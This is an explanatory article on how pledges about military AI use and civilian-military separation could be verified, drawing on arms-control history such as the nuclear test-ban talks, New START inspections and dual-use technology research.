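# Verifying Pledges About Military AI Use and the Separation of Civilian and Military Functions

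## What do these pledges promise, and what does verifying one involve?

Pledges about military AI are public or contractual promises to limit what armed forces do with artificial intelligence or to keep two parts of an organisation's AI work separate. A recent example is the agreement that the US Treasury Secretary announced after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two agreed to launch no major military operation without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

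Some pledges are legally binding and others are not, but Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from the history of arms control that legal status has had little to do with whether an agreement held. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to restrict missile exports, has had some success. On their account, a state usually complies because it fears that its rivals will answer a violation in kind. That fear can restrain a state only if its rivals can detect the violation, which is the purpose of verification.

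### Four kinds of pledge

A state may pledge to limit its own military use of AI. Examples include the Shenzhen understanding and the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* called the statement the first step of its kind between the two countries. Rival governments, allies and the state's own citizens want assurance that the government is keeping its promise, but none of them can see inside a command post to check which recommendations came from software, how long the officer looked at them, or whether the officer was free to refuse.

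A supplier may limit what its customer does, as when an AI developer sells a model to a defence ministry on condition that nobody uses it for certain named purposes, such as fully autonomous weapons. The best-known examples are Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with the US military. The company wants to know whether the ministry keeps to the terms, while the company's staff and the public want to know whether the company would notice a breach and do anything about it. The ministry uses the model on its own side, possibly on classified networks that the company's engineers cannot enter.

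Pledges about military AI use and pledges to separate civilian and military functions are both use pledges, meaning that they rule out a purpose. A separation pledge is a promise to keep two functions of one state or organisation apart, and the oldest large-scale example is nuclear. Since 1970 the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has required states without such weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The closest AI counterpart is a foreign buyer's promise to use advanced chips for civilian work. The exporting government wants assurance but cannot see what jobs run on the chips once they have left the country. Honest buyers and sellers also stand to gain from a workable check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,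 2025) notes that US controls on high-end AI chips cover more than a dozen countries and restrict harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. If exporters could verify how buyers use the chips, they might sell more of them without giving up the security aim.

Finally, a developer may promise to keep safety decisions separate from deployment decisions. Typically, it gives a safety committee the power to hold back a model and promises that the people under pressure to release it will not overrule the committee. Governments, customers and the public want assurance that this promise is kept, but they cannot see the committee's meetings, the minutes, or the conversations beforehand. Baker and colleagues give grounds for concern, citing press reports that leading AI companies fell short of commitments to invest in safety, rushed product releases, and suppressed whistleblowers.

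A breach of a use pledge is easier to describe than a breach of a separation pledge. Use pledges forbid particular acts, such as firing a weapon without human approval. Under a separation pledge, both functions are legitimate, and a breach occurs when one is used for or interferes with the other, as when a civilian data centre runs a military job for a week or a sales director pressures a safety reviewer.

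### Monitoring, verification and the eleventh data centre

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a party does. Verification means using that evidence to judge whether the party keeps its pledge. *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a United Nations expert panel report, combines the two by defining verification as gathering and analysing information to reach a judgement on compliance. Separating them is still useful, because people can agree on the evidence and disagree on the judgement.

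In the early 1980s, for example, US satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward. Podvig and Woolf (2019) recount in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that nobody disputed the radar's existence. The Soviet Union argued that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site. It admitted the violation only years after the satellites detected the radar.

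Under the US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties, each side judged the other's compliance for itself and took its complaints to a joint commission; no neutral party ruled on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* calls judging compliance essentially a political process, because leaders must decide what ambiguous evidence means and how much risk they will accept.

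Verification also has to establish whether a party's declaration is correct, meaning true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it contains everything it should. Suppose a state declares ten data centres and promises that all of its AI chips do civilian work. Inspectors visit all ten, count the chips, compare the logs with the declared jobs, and find everything in order. They have good evidence that the declaration is correct, but they have learned nothing about an eleventh data centre that the state left off the list, and inspecting the ten more carefully won't change that. Evidence about the eleventh has to come from elsewhere, such as a satellite photograph of a new power line, a customs record of chips that never turned up in the count, or an engineer who worked there.

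The IAEA ran into this problem in Iraq. Its safeguards had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, and they missed a secret weapons programme that was discovered in 1991. In South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, the agency obtained "any time, anywhere" access to check whether the government had declared all of its past work. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) conclude from these cases in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that checking whether a declaration is correct and checking whether it is complete can call for different methods and degrees of intrusion.

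Baker and colleagues make the same division in checking AI computing, and add that a declaration can be incomplete because of either a hidden building or a hidden job inside a known one. Paper declarations can also be incomplete. A developer that hands over the minutes of ten safety meetings has not shown whether other conversations went unrecorded.

### Where the evidence comes from

States can observe each other remotely without permission. They call their own satellites, radars and electronic listening posts "national technical means", and they would run them with or without a treaty because the same instruments supply ordinary intelligence. The partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the first US–Soviet missile agreements in 1972 relied on these alone. Their great advantage is reach, since inspectors see only one place on one day. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes remote collection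 as the only way to look for forbidden activity at other times and locations. This reach is much less useful for AI. A satellite can pick out a large data centre, but its images cannot show whether the computers are running a weather forecast or a targeting system. Mittelsteadt (2021) writes in *AI Verification* that AI software leaves no obvious outward mark on weapons either, so someone watching a drone fly cannot easily tell whether a person or a program is in control.

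Access is the evidence that the inspected party agrees to give. It includes data exchanges, seals and cameras on equipment, and on-site inspections by outsiders under agreed rules. Access can be extensive. In the first eleven months of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. The United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States. Inspectors did not have to visit every declared site, because they arrived at one of many at short notice, so a false entry anywhere in the data carried some risk of exposure.

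But the host has a large say in how much access inspectors get. Many agreements provide for managed access, which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the pledge, and inspection protocols tend to forbid whatever they do not expressly allow. Inspections are also expensive because they interrupt work. This is one reason why, as Mayhew and colleagues report, regular inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention generally take place no more than three times in ten years.

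The remaining source of evidence is people and documents from inside: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, leaked or subpoenaed records, and whatever a foreign intelligence service obtains. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple and well precedented, unlike most of the technical devices they discuss, which engineers have yet to build or test properly. Insiders can also explain why a decision was made, which no instrument records. For a promise about who may overrule whom, that is most of what an outsider needs to know. But nobody can predict how well these methods will work, because that depends on how many people know of a breach, how loyal they are and, in interviews, how well they lie. A government that learns of a breach through espionage may also be unable to convince anyone else without exposing its source.

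These sources are more useful together. An inspector can use a satellite image to decide where to ask for access, and an insider can explain why the numbers at a declared site are inconsistent.

### Three kinds of opacity

Armed forces that keep a pledge still have reasons for secrecy. An accurate, current list of where a country keeps its missiles is excellent evidence that it respects a limit on missiles, but an enemy could also use the list to choose targets. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who treat this as a basic obstacle to arms control because the openness that reassures one side may expose the other's weaknesses. When Americans debated New START, some critics feared that the United States would learn too little about Russian forces, and others feared that Russia would learn too much about American ones. Military AI raises the same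 problem, since a full account of how a system picks targets would help an enemy fool it.

Companies keep secrets for a different reason, to protect what they sell. Much of the confidentiality in IAEA nuclear safeguards also protects industrial designs. The problem is more acute for AI because a trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who can read the whole list can in principle copy the product. Touring an enrichment plant does not give an inspector a copy of the plant. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, warn that unrestrained verification could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever does the checking. They propose limiting it to very large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months, and using technology that tests a claim without revealing the model or data behind it.

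Models are also hard to interpret. Even if a government and its supplier gave an inspector full access, the inspector would still face billions of numbers that no person wrote. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, but it doesn't make them legible. Mittelsteadt says even the most talented engineers cannot decipher such software. Testers can record what the model does on sample inputs, but this doesn't establish what it would do on others. The weights also contain no record of how the model has been used, and the same model can both summarise supply reports and rank targets.

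A remedy for one kind of opacity may not help with another. Managed access can protect a military secret during an inspection, but it does not make a model easier to interpret. Better tools for interpreting weights would not show whether a sales director pressured a safety reviewer. Inspectors can sometimes avoid the opaque parts of a system. To check that a human controls a weapon, Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the software that fires it and tracing where that software's commands come from.

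### Three questions to put to any pledge

What observable fact would show a breach? Who could see that fact? Would they see it in time to act?

The answer to the first question depends heavily on wording. According to Podvig and Woolf, many of the early US–Soviet disputes grew out of vague treaty language. The Shenzhen understanding is vague too, because neither government has said which operations are "major" or how much human involvement is enough. The Chinese state-media account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning a military pledge. Even clear wording does not always help. The United Nations panel warned that where goods have both civilian and military uses, outsiders may be unable to detect a violation or confirm that what they found was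 illicit.

The people who could see whether a pledge is being kept are very often inside the organisation that made it, such as the officer at the console, the ministry's system administrator or a member of the safety committee. An outsider then has to ask what would lead one of them to disclose the evidence, and what that person would risk by doing so.

The United States has long judged treaties by whether it could detect violations in time. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms agreements with the Soviet Union, wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. That standard was demanding even for missiles, which take years to develop and deploy. It is harder to meet for AI, because a software update can remove a human approval step in minutes. If an outsider learns a month after a model's release that managers overruled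 the safety committee, the outsider has proof of the breach, but the model is already in use.

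## Why is military use of AI hard to tell from civilian use?

An outsider could check almost any pledge about weapons by going anywhere and looking at everything, but states rarely allow that. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often save money and keep the same balance of power by cutting back together. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main reason they seldom agree to do so is their reluctance to open their territory to inspectors. Inspections could settle each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, which is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare, but inspectors also learn more than they came for, such as where a base's guards stand.

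Pledges about military AI use are unusually hard to verify. Military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to examine them closely, but AI is used so widely in the armed forces and the economy that close inspection reveals a great deal about both.

### The access that reveals cheating also reveals weakness

Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a game between a state that may arm in secret and a rival that wants to prevent it. An attempt to arm costs the state *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the rival still detects it with probability τ. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be newly armed than caught and punished. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Finally, δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Cheating does not pay as long as

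$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

The left side is the reward the cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus the cost. A weapon that would shift the balance of power further has a larger *G*, so the rival needs a higher τ, and so closer monitoring.

Closer monitoring can also help the rival win a war. Above some level of monitoring (τ), the rival would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or to build its own arms than by keeping the agreement. Suppose that deterring cheating requires at least a 60 per cent chance of detection, but access that gives more than a 40 per cent chance would leave the inspected state open to attack. No inspection scheme could then satisfy both sides. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two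 sides could always agree on enough access, however tempting the weapon.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters, so Saddam had a reason to keep inspectors out even when he had no weapons to hide. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

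Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because the Admiralty feared that other countries would learn how far its stocks of war material had run down. But it agreed to limits on battleships, which took years to build and stood in the open, where foreign spies could count them. The arms races of this period and the Cold War together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending a milder trade-off between transparency and security would have prevented.

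Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The American and Soviet governments came to regard the risk as small and signed the treaty in 1987. The sensor could do this because the banned missiles differed physically from the permitted ones, whereas military and civilian AI workloads on the same chips may not differ in any way that a sensor outside the building could detect.

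### Distinguishability and integration

The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors must look and what else they would see. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that both depend on the technology. Nearly every technology has military and civilian uses, so they consider the label "dual use" too crude to explain why states managed to limit some weapons but failed to limit others. They use two measures instead.

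Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The first is physical properties. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while some disease agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic. The second is the development path, or whether the same equipment and production steps lead to both products. The third is deployment patterns, which can separate otherwise similar technologies. In the 1970s, the superpowers launched space rockets from above-ground pads at well-known sites and kept many of their nuclear missiles in underground silos. The fourth is the speed of conversion, which matters because a slow conversion gives outsiders time to notice it.

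Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by pervasiveness, meaning the range of tasks the technology performs, and by marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread further. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn beyond whether a country is keeping its pledge. Under a ban on armed drones, for example, inspectors might visit a civilian drone factory to check that it was not secretly arming its products. They would also see how quickly the country could build other military drones in a war, and they might learn the design of a valuable commercial power system. Nuclear technology is less integrated, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns much less about the country's tanks and aircraft.

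Combining the two measures gives four categories:

| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **The technology has few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements, at first without inspections | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **The technology has many uses** | Warships in the 1920s and 1930s: agreements that each side checked with its own intelligence | Space technology after 1970: repeated talks and no new agreement on weapons |

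Long-range missiles were the easiest to limit, because states could tell them from space rockets by satellite and inspect them without exposing much else. Nuclear inspections have to be intrusive, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but states could tolerate them because nuclear work is fairly isolated from the rest of their forces. Warship inspectors might have learned about other vessels in the same shipyards, so the naval powers did without inspections.

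Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining category, at the bottom right of the table, the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to restrict anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Inspections might have settled the matter, but by then satellites had so many military and commercial uses that the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

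### How strong is the evidence?

The data set in *Dual Use Deception* covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 episodes. Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Biotechnology is the only one of the five on which states reached an agreement, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification protocol. States reached agreements in most episodes in the other three categories. Vaynman and Volpe score 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

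Those scores deserve some caution because Vaynman and Volpe defined the categories, placed the technologies in them and judged the results. Five episodes are also little evidence for a general rule about the dead zone, and the table lists no attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles. A bigger problem is that chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology receive the same marks: hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology in the same category as nuclear, and states did agree to intrusive chemical inspections. Something besides the marks must explain the difference, so a technology's place in the table is partly a matter of judgement.

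Two studies co-written by Jane Vaynman also disagree about why the most successful case, Cold War missile limits, worked. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The United States demanded inspections of both missile and space-launch sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the two sides could limit missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets. Space launchers had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos, so American analysts could tell them apart with little help from better cameras. If satellites made the difference, better monitoring tools could one day make an agreement on AI workable, but if the rockets did, governments would have to change how they build and deploy AI before any monitoring tool could help much.

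### Where does AI fall?

In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI by agreement "will face insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect AI to spread so widely that states will refuse to show their algorithms, for fear of exposing other forces or commercial products. This is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies in their data set. An online appendix rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but they left both out of the data set because they are not weapons. They add that the absence of a treaty on such goods proves little, because states have had little to gain from limiting them.

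"AI" also covers several things that an outsider would observe in different ways. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI, applies the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It finds that distinguishability varies a good deal between a model's inputs, the model itself, the system built around it and the way people deploy it.

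**Chips and data centres** are the easiest part of the AI supply chain to find. Training a leading model uses so much electricity and cooling water, and gives off so much heat, that satellites and other sensors may reveal the site. Hickey therefore rates the distinguishability of compute as low to medium, above that of data or algorithms. Some chips for use in the field may also stand out, because armed forces often need them to be durable and secure more than fast. But finding a data centre does not reveal what it runs, and it can be switched from civilian to military work without new construction.

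Large clusters are visible, which is still a real objection to the most pessimistic reading of the dead zone. Two governments could agree to cap the total size of their clusters without needing to know the purpose of each job. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers had a similar option between the wars. They could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to tell an army lorry from a delivery lorry, but their economies would have lost the benefits of motor vehicles. Hickey likewise calls control of compute a coarse tool that tends to restrict both civilian and military work.

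**Model weights** do worst on nearly every attribute. Someone could copy or steal them without being easily detected, because the file that holds them is small. Civilian and military models share most of their development path, because both start with costly training on very broad data. Converting a model is fast and cheap, because a developer can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Hickey describes how satellite and sensor data could turn an object-recognition model into one that spots enemy missile movements. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could likewise help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey expects the distinction to fade as models become more general, and they have become much more general since he wrote.

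Hickey points out that fine-tuning data is better evidence of a developer's purpose than the huge general collection used at the start of training, so an inspector could learn a lot by asking for it. But if the purpose is military, the data may consist of the images and sensor readings that an armed force most wants to hide, and inspectors would again face the full trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

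**Applications** are somewhat easier to distinguish, and Hickey rates software as medium on this measure. He observes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. The same program can plan deliveries for a supermarket or for an army. Evidence about the user exists outside the program, in contracts, customer accounts and access policies. Knowing the customer may be enough to verify a promise to sell only to civilians. It helps little with a use pledge like those in the AI companies' military contracts, because the customer is already known to be a defence ministry and verifiers need to find out which task the ministry has given the model.

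**Weapon platforms** are the most promising layer, because missiles, ships and large aircraft are specialised objects. Hickey reports that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported a plan to deploy Aegis, an American missile-defence system, in the Black Sea, because it would have done little against Russian missiles. The hardware's limits gave Russia evidence of American intentions that a promise could not. A more general AI model might weaken such evidence by letting the system handle targets it was not designed for, but it could not extend the interceptor's range.

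CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a Stanford research centre's summary of a talk by Vaynman and Volpe, reaches a similar conclusion. It places foundation models in the dead zone and suggests that it may be more productive to ask how AI will change existing weapon platforms, which governments have a better chance of controlling. This approach would help with a pledge to limit the number or range of certain drones, but would do little for a pledge to keep a human in control of them, because the same aircraft can fly with or without one. Platforms can also become harder to distinguish over time. In Vaynman and Volpe's data, drones moved into the dead zone in 2006, as cheap civilian models began to spread.

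### Commercial data centres on Air Force land

Civilian and military AI are also moving physically closer together. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease land on five bases for large AI data centres, each planned to reach at least 100 megawatts. The bases are Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, private companies will pay for, own and run the centres, which "will primarily support commercial use". There is no requirement or guarantee that the Air Force will use them. Any Air Force unit that became a customer would negotiate an agreement separate from the lease.

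A foreign analyst would have trouble classifying these sites, even though nothing here suggests that the Air Force is hiding military computing behind commercial tenants. The buildings are probably civilian, but in Vaynman and Volpe's terms location is part of the deployment pattern, and a building inside an air base would normally count as military. Their use could also change without any visible sign, because an Air Force unit could contract with the owner to use the computers. The power supply may also connect the base to its tenants, since the Air Force wants first claim on electricity from any dedicated plant during a grid failure.

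The leases could also make disclosure riskier, because an inspector checking a commercial data centre at Edwards, where the Air Force tests aircraft, might have to cross a military site to reach it. The Department of the Air Force plans to move the base fence where feasible, so that workers can reach a data centre without passing through base security. Moving the fence would also make outside inspections less risky. Where the fence cannot move, data-centre staff will have to meet the base's security requirements.

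### How much does the technology decide?

Vaynman and Volpe ask how technology affects cooperation between states when other things are equal, which is seldom the case. They do not claim that technology settles whether states cooperate. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check some 7,000 German factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. The firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under the guise of railway work. By the logic of the dead zone, no government should have accepted inspections under such conditions. Germany accepted them, including repeated surprise visits, because it had lost the war and had little choice.

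Others doubt that verification is the first problem to solve. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) considers why adversaries negotiate at all before turning to how agreements are enforced. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it. If he is right, making AI easier to inspect would achieve very little.

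The Cold War record counts against the strongest version of that view. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on long-range missiles, which they could distinguish from space rockets. In the same period, their talks on anti-satellite weapons stalled over what counted as a weapon. The rivalry was the same in both negotiations, so it cannot by itself explain why only one succeeded, though it may still explain why neither went further.

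Governments can also make a technology's military uses easier to distinguish from its civilian ones. Hickey suggests separate development paths for civilian and military hardware, and clearer rules for military testing and deployment. A state could go further and keep its military AI work in marked buildings, on chips that no civilian customer uses. Its armed forces would then give up some of the cheap commercial computing that makes AI attractive to them, and the marked buildings would be obvious targets in a war. Rivals would also need some reason to believe that no military work was happening in unmarked buildings.

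Vaynman and Volpe propose to avoid the problem by restricting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Outsiders would then watch for the effects of an action without needing to see inside the system. This suits a promise not to attack a certain kind of target, since an attack leaves evidence. But they acknowledge that other states can respond only after the damage is done. Some pledges also concern conduct with no distinctive effects. For example, a strike that software launched on its own can leave the same crater as one that an officer approved.

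## How much certainty is enough?

An underground nuclear test and a small earthquake can produce nearly the same seismometer reading. This made it harder for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963. Leaders on both sides saw advantages in a ban, and their scientists could discuss the physics together, but the governments never agreed on how much doubt to accept. Anyone who verifies a pledge about military AI will face the same question, because the evidence will rarely rule out cheating.

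### Three inspections a year or seven

In March 1958, when radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular around the world, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) draws on declassified American documents, so it covers Washington's reasoning better than Moscow's. The experts concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, less than half the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor called for an inspection. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate.

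Explosions and earthquakes shake the ground differently. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock equally in all directions, so it mostly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of the Earth's crust slip past each other, which mostly produces shear waves that move the rock from side to side. Seismologists can combine several such clues to separate the two with high confidence down to low yields, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress. But small events are much harder to classify, because their signals are weaker and small earthquakes are very common. In 1959 the physicist Robert Bacher, who led a review for the US government, described seismology as still in its infancy.

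American officials soon became less confident. US Air Force analysts studied data from a series of American underground tests in late 1958 and concluded that far more earthquakes could be mistaken for tests than the Geneva experts had thought. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so highly classified that a new review did not find the error until several years later. Meanwhile, the White House science adviser told President Eisenhower that catching a series of small tests might require inspecting about 1,700 tremors a year.

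The other development was a theory that a nuclear test could be muffled. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a blast in a large enough underground cavity would spread its pressure over so much rock that the seismic signal would shrink dramatically. Bacher's panel could not fault the theory but doubted that it was practical, and a State Department adviser thought digging the cavity would be nearly impossible. Harold Brown, a scientist with the American delegation, reported at the end of 1959 that muffling would be much easier than people had assumed. Nearly thirty years later, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that no method of evasion was credible above ten kilotons, though a country might still hide a few very small tests.

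On-site inspections were supposed to settle the doubtful cases. Khrushchev suggested in 1959 that each side should have a fixed number a year, so that nobody could veto them, and the two governments spent four years arguing over the number. American officials had discussed 100 inspections a year before proposing 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain size. The Soviet Union offered three in the summer of 1960. The United States reduced its demand to 12 in 1961, to between eight and ten in 1962, and to seven in February 1963. According to the chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted inspections only to send in spies. Khrushchev returned to two or three at the end of 1962, claiming that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that this would be enough. Dean denied it, and his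 interpreter supported him.

Seismology does not explain why the Americans stopped at seven inspections and the Soviets at three. By 1962 American researchers had found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than they had feared, and in March 1963 The Harvard Crimson reported that better detection had made the American demand look unwarranted. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet side would not go above three. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough, because the governments had not agreed how the inspections would work.

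Both governments also saw inspections as a way to gather intelligence. Eisenhower liked them partly because they would place qualified observers inside a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Their views reflect the trade-off between assurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, summarises the disagreement similarly. Americans considered promises to disarm without controls empty gestures, while Soviet officials considered controls without disarmament little better than espionage.

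The pause in nuclear testing ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests during a crisis over Berlin. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study of negotiations with hostile states, lists several problems that had hampered the test-ban talks, including doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over world opinion.

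In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty because they could not agree on how to handle them. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Each side could detect those tests without entering the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty prevented a great deal of fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to test routinely underground.

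The American government held out even though Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had argued that the country ran a greater risk without a comprehensive test ban than with one, even if the inspections were imperfect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with him, partly because they feared Soviet cheating but also because they believed the United States needed more tests to keep its lead in nuclear weapons. More inspections could not have resolved that second objection.

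### Did the Soviet Union test above 150 kilotons?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, though both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Explosions near 150 kilotons are easy to detect and to tell from earthquakes, but their yields were hard to measure accurately enough to know whether they were over the limit.

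Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, meaning the energy it releases, from the size of the waves it produces. They correct the reading for distance to get a magnitude, *m*, and then use a formula of the type

$$m = a + b\,\log_{10} Y$$

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. As Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain, researchers worked out this relationship from American explosions in Nevada whose yields the government had published. The values of *a* and *b* therefore describe Nevada, where hot and possibly partly molten rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. An explosion there produces a larger magnitude than an equal explosion in Nevada, so an analyst who uses the Nevada formula will overestimate its yield.

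Small errors in magnitude cause large errors in estimated yield. If *b* is 0.8, for example, setting *a* too low by 0.24 doubles the estimate, so a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit appears to be 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Carter administration began to correct for this bias, and tests that had looked like violations now appeared compliant. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accused the administration of adjusting its calculations to avoid confronting Moscow. The suspicion was understandable, since a correction that removes every awkward result deserves scrutiny and no American had yet measured a Soviet test on site. The Reagan administration later told Congress that several Soviet tests were "likely" violations.

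The Office of Technology Assessment examined the same record and found a pattern consistent with compliance. About ten of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, roughly as many appeared to exceed it. This would be expected if both countries tested up to the limit, because about half of all measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will be slightly too high.

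Much of the argument in Washington was about what the measurement error implied. Officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning the true yield had a 95 per cent chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A Pentagon official told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. The chance of two such tests both measuring that low was about one in 1,600, and for three it was about one in 64,000.

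Those reassuring odds depend on the errors being random and independent. If a seismologist misjudges the geology of a test site, the mistake affects the estimate for every test there in the same way, and a cheat who knew about it could exploit it repeatedly. More seismic readings would not reveal the mistake. To find it, someone had to measure an explosion at the site by another method and compare the results.

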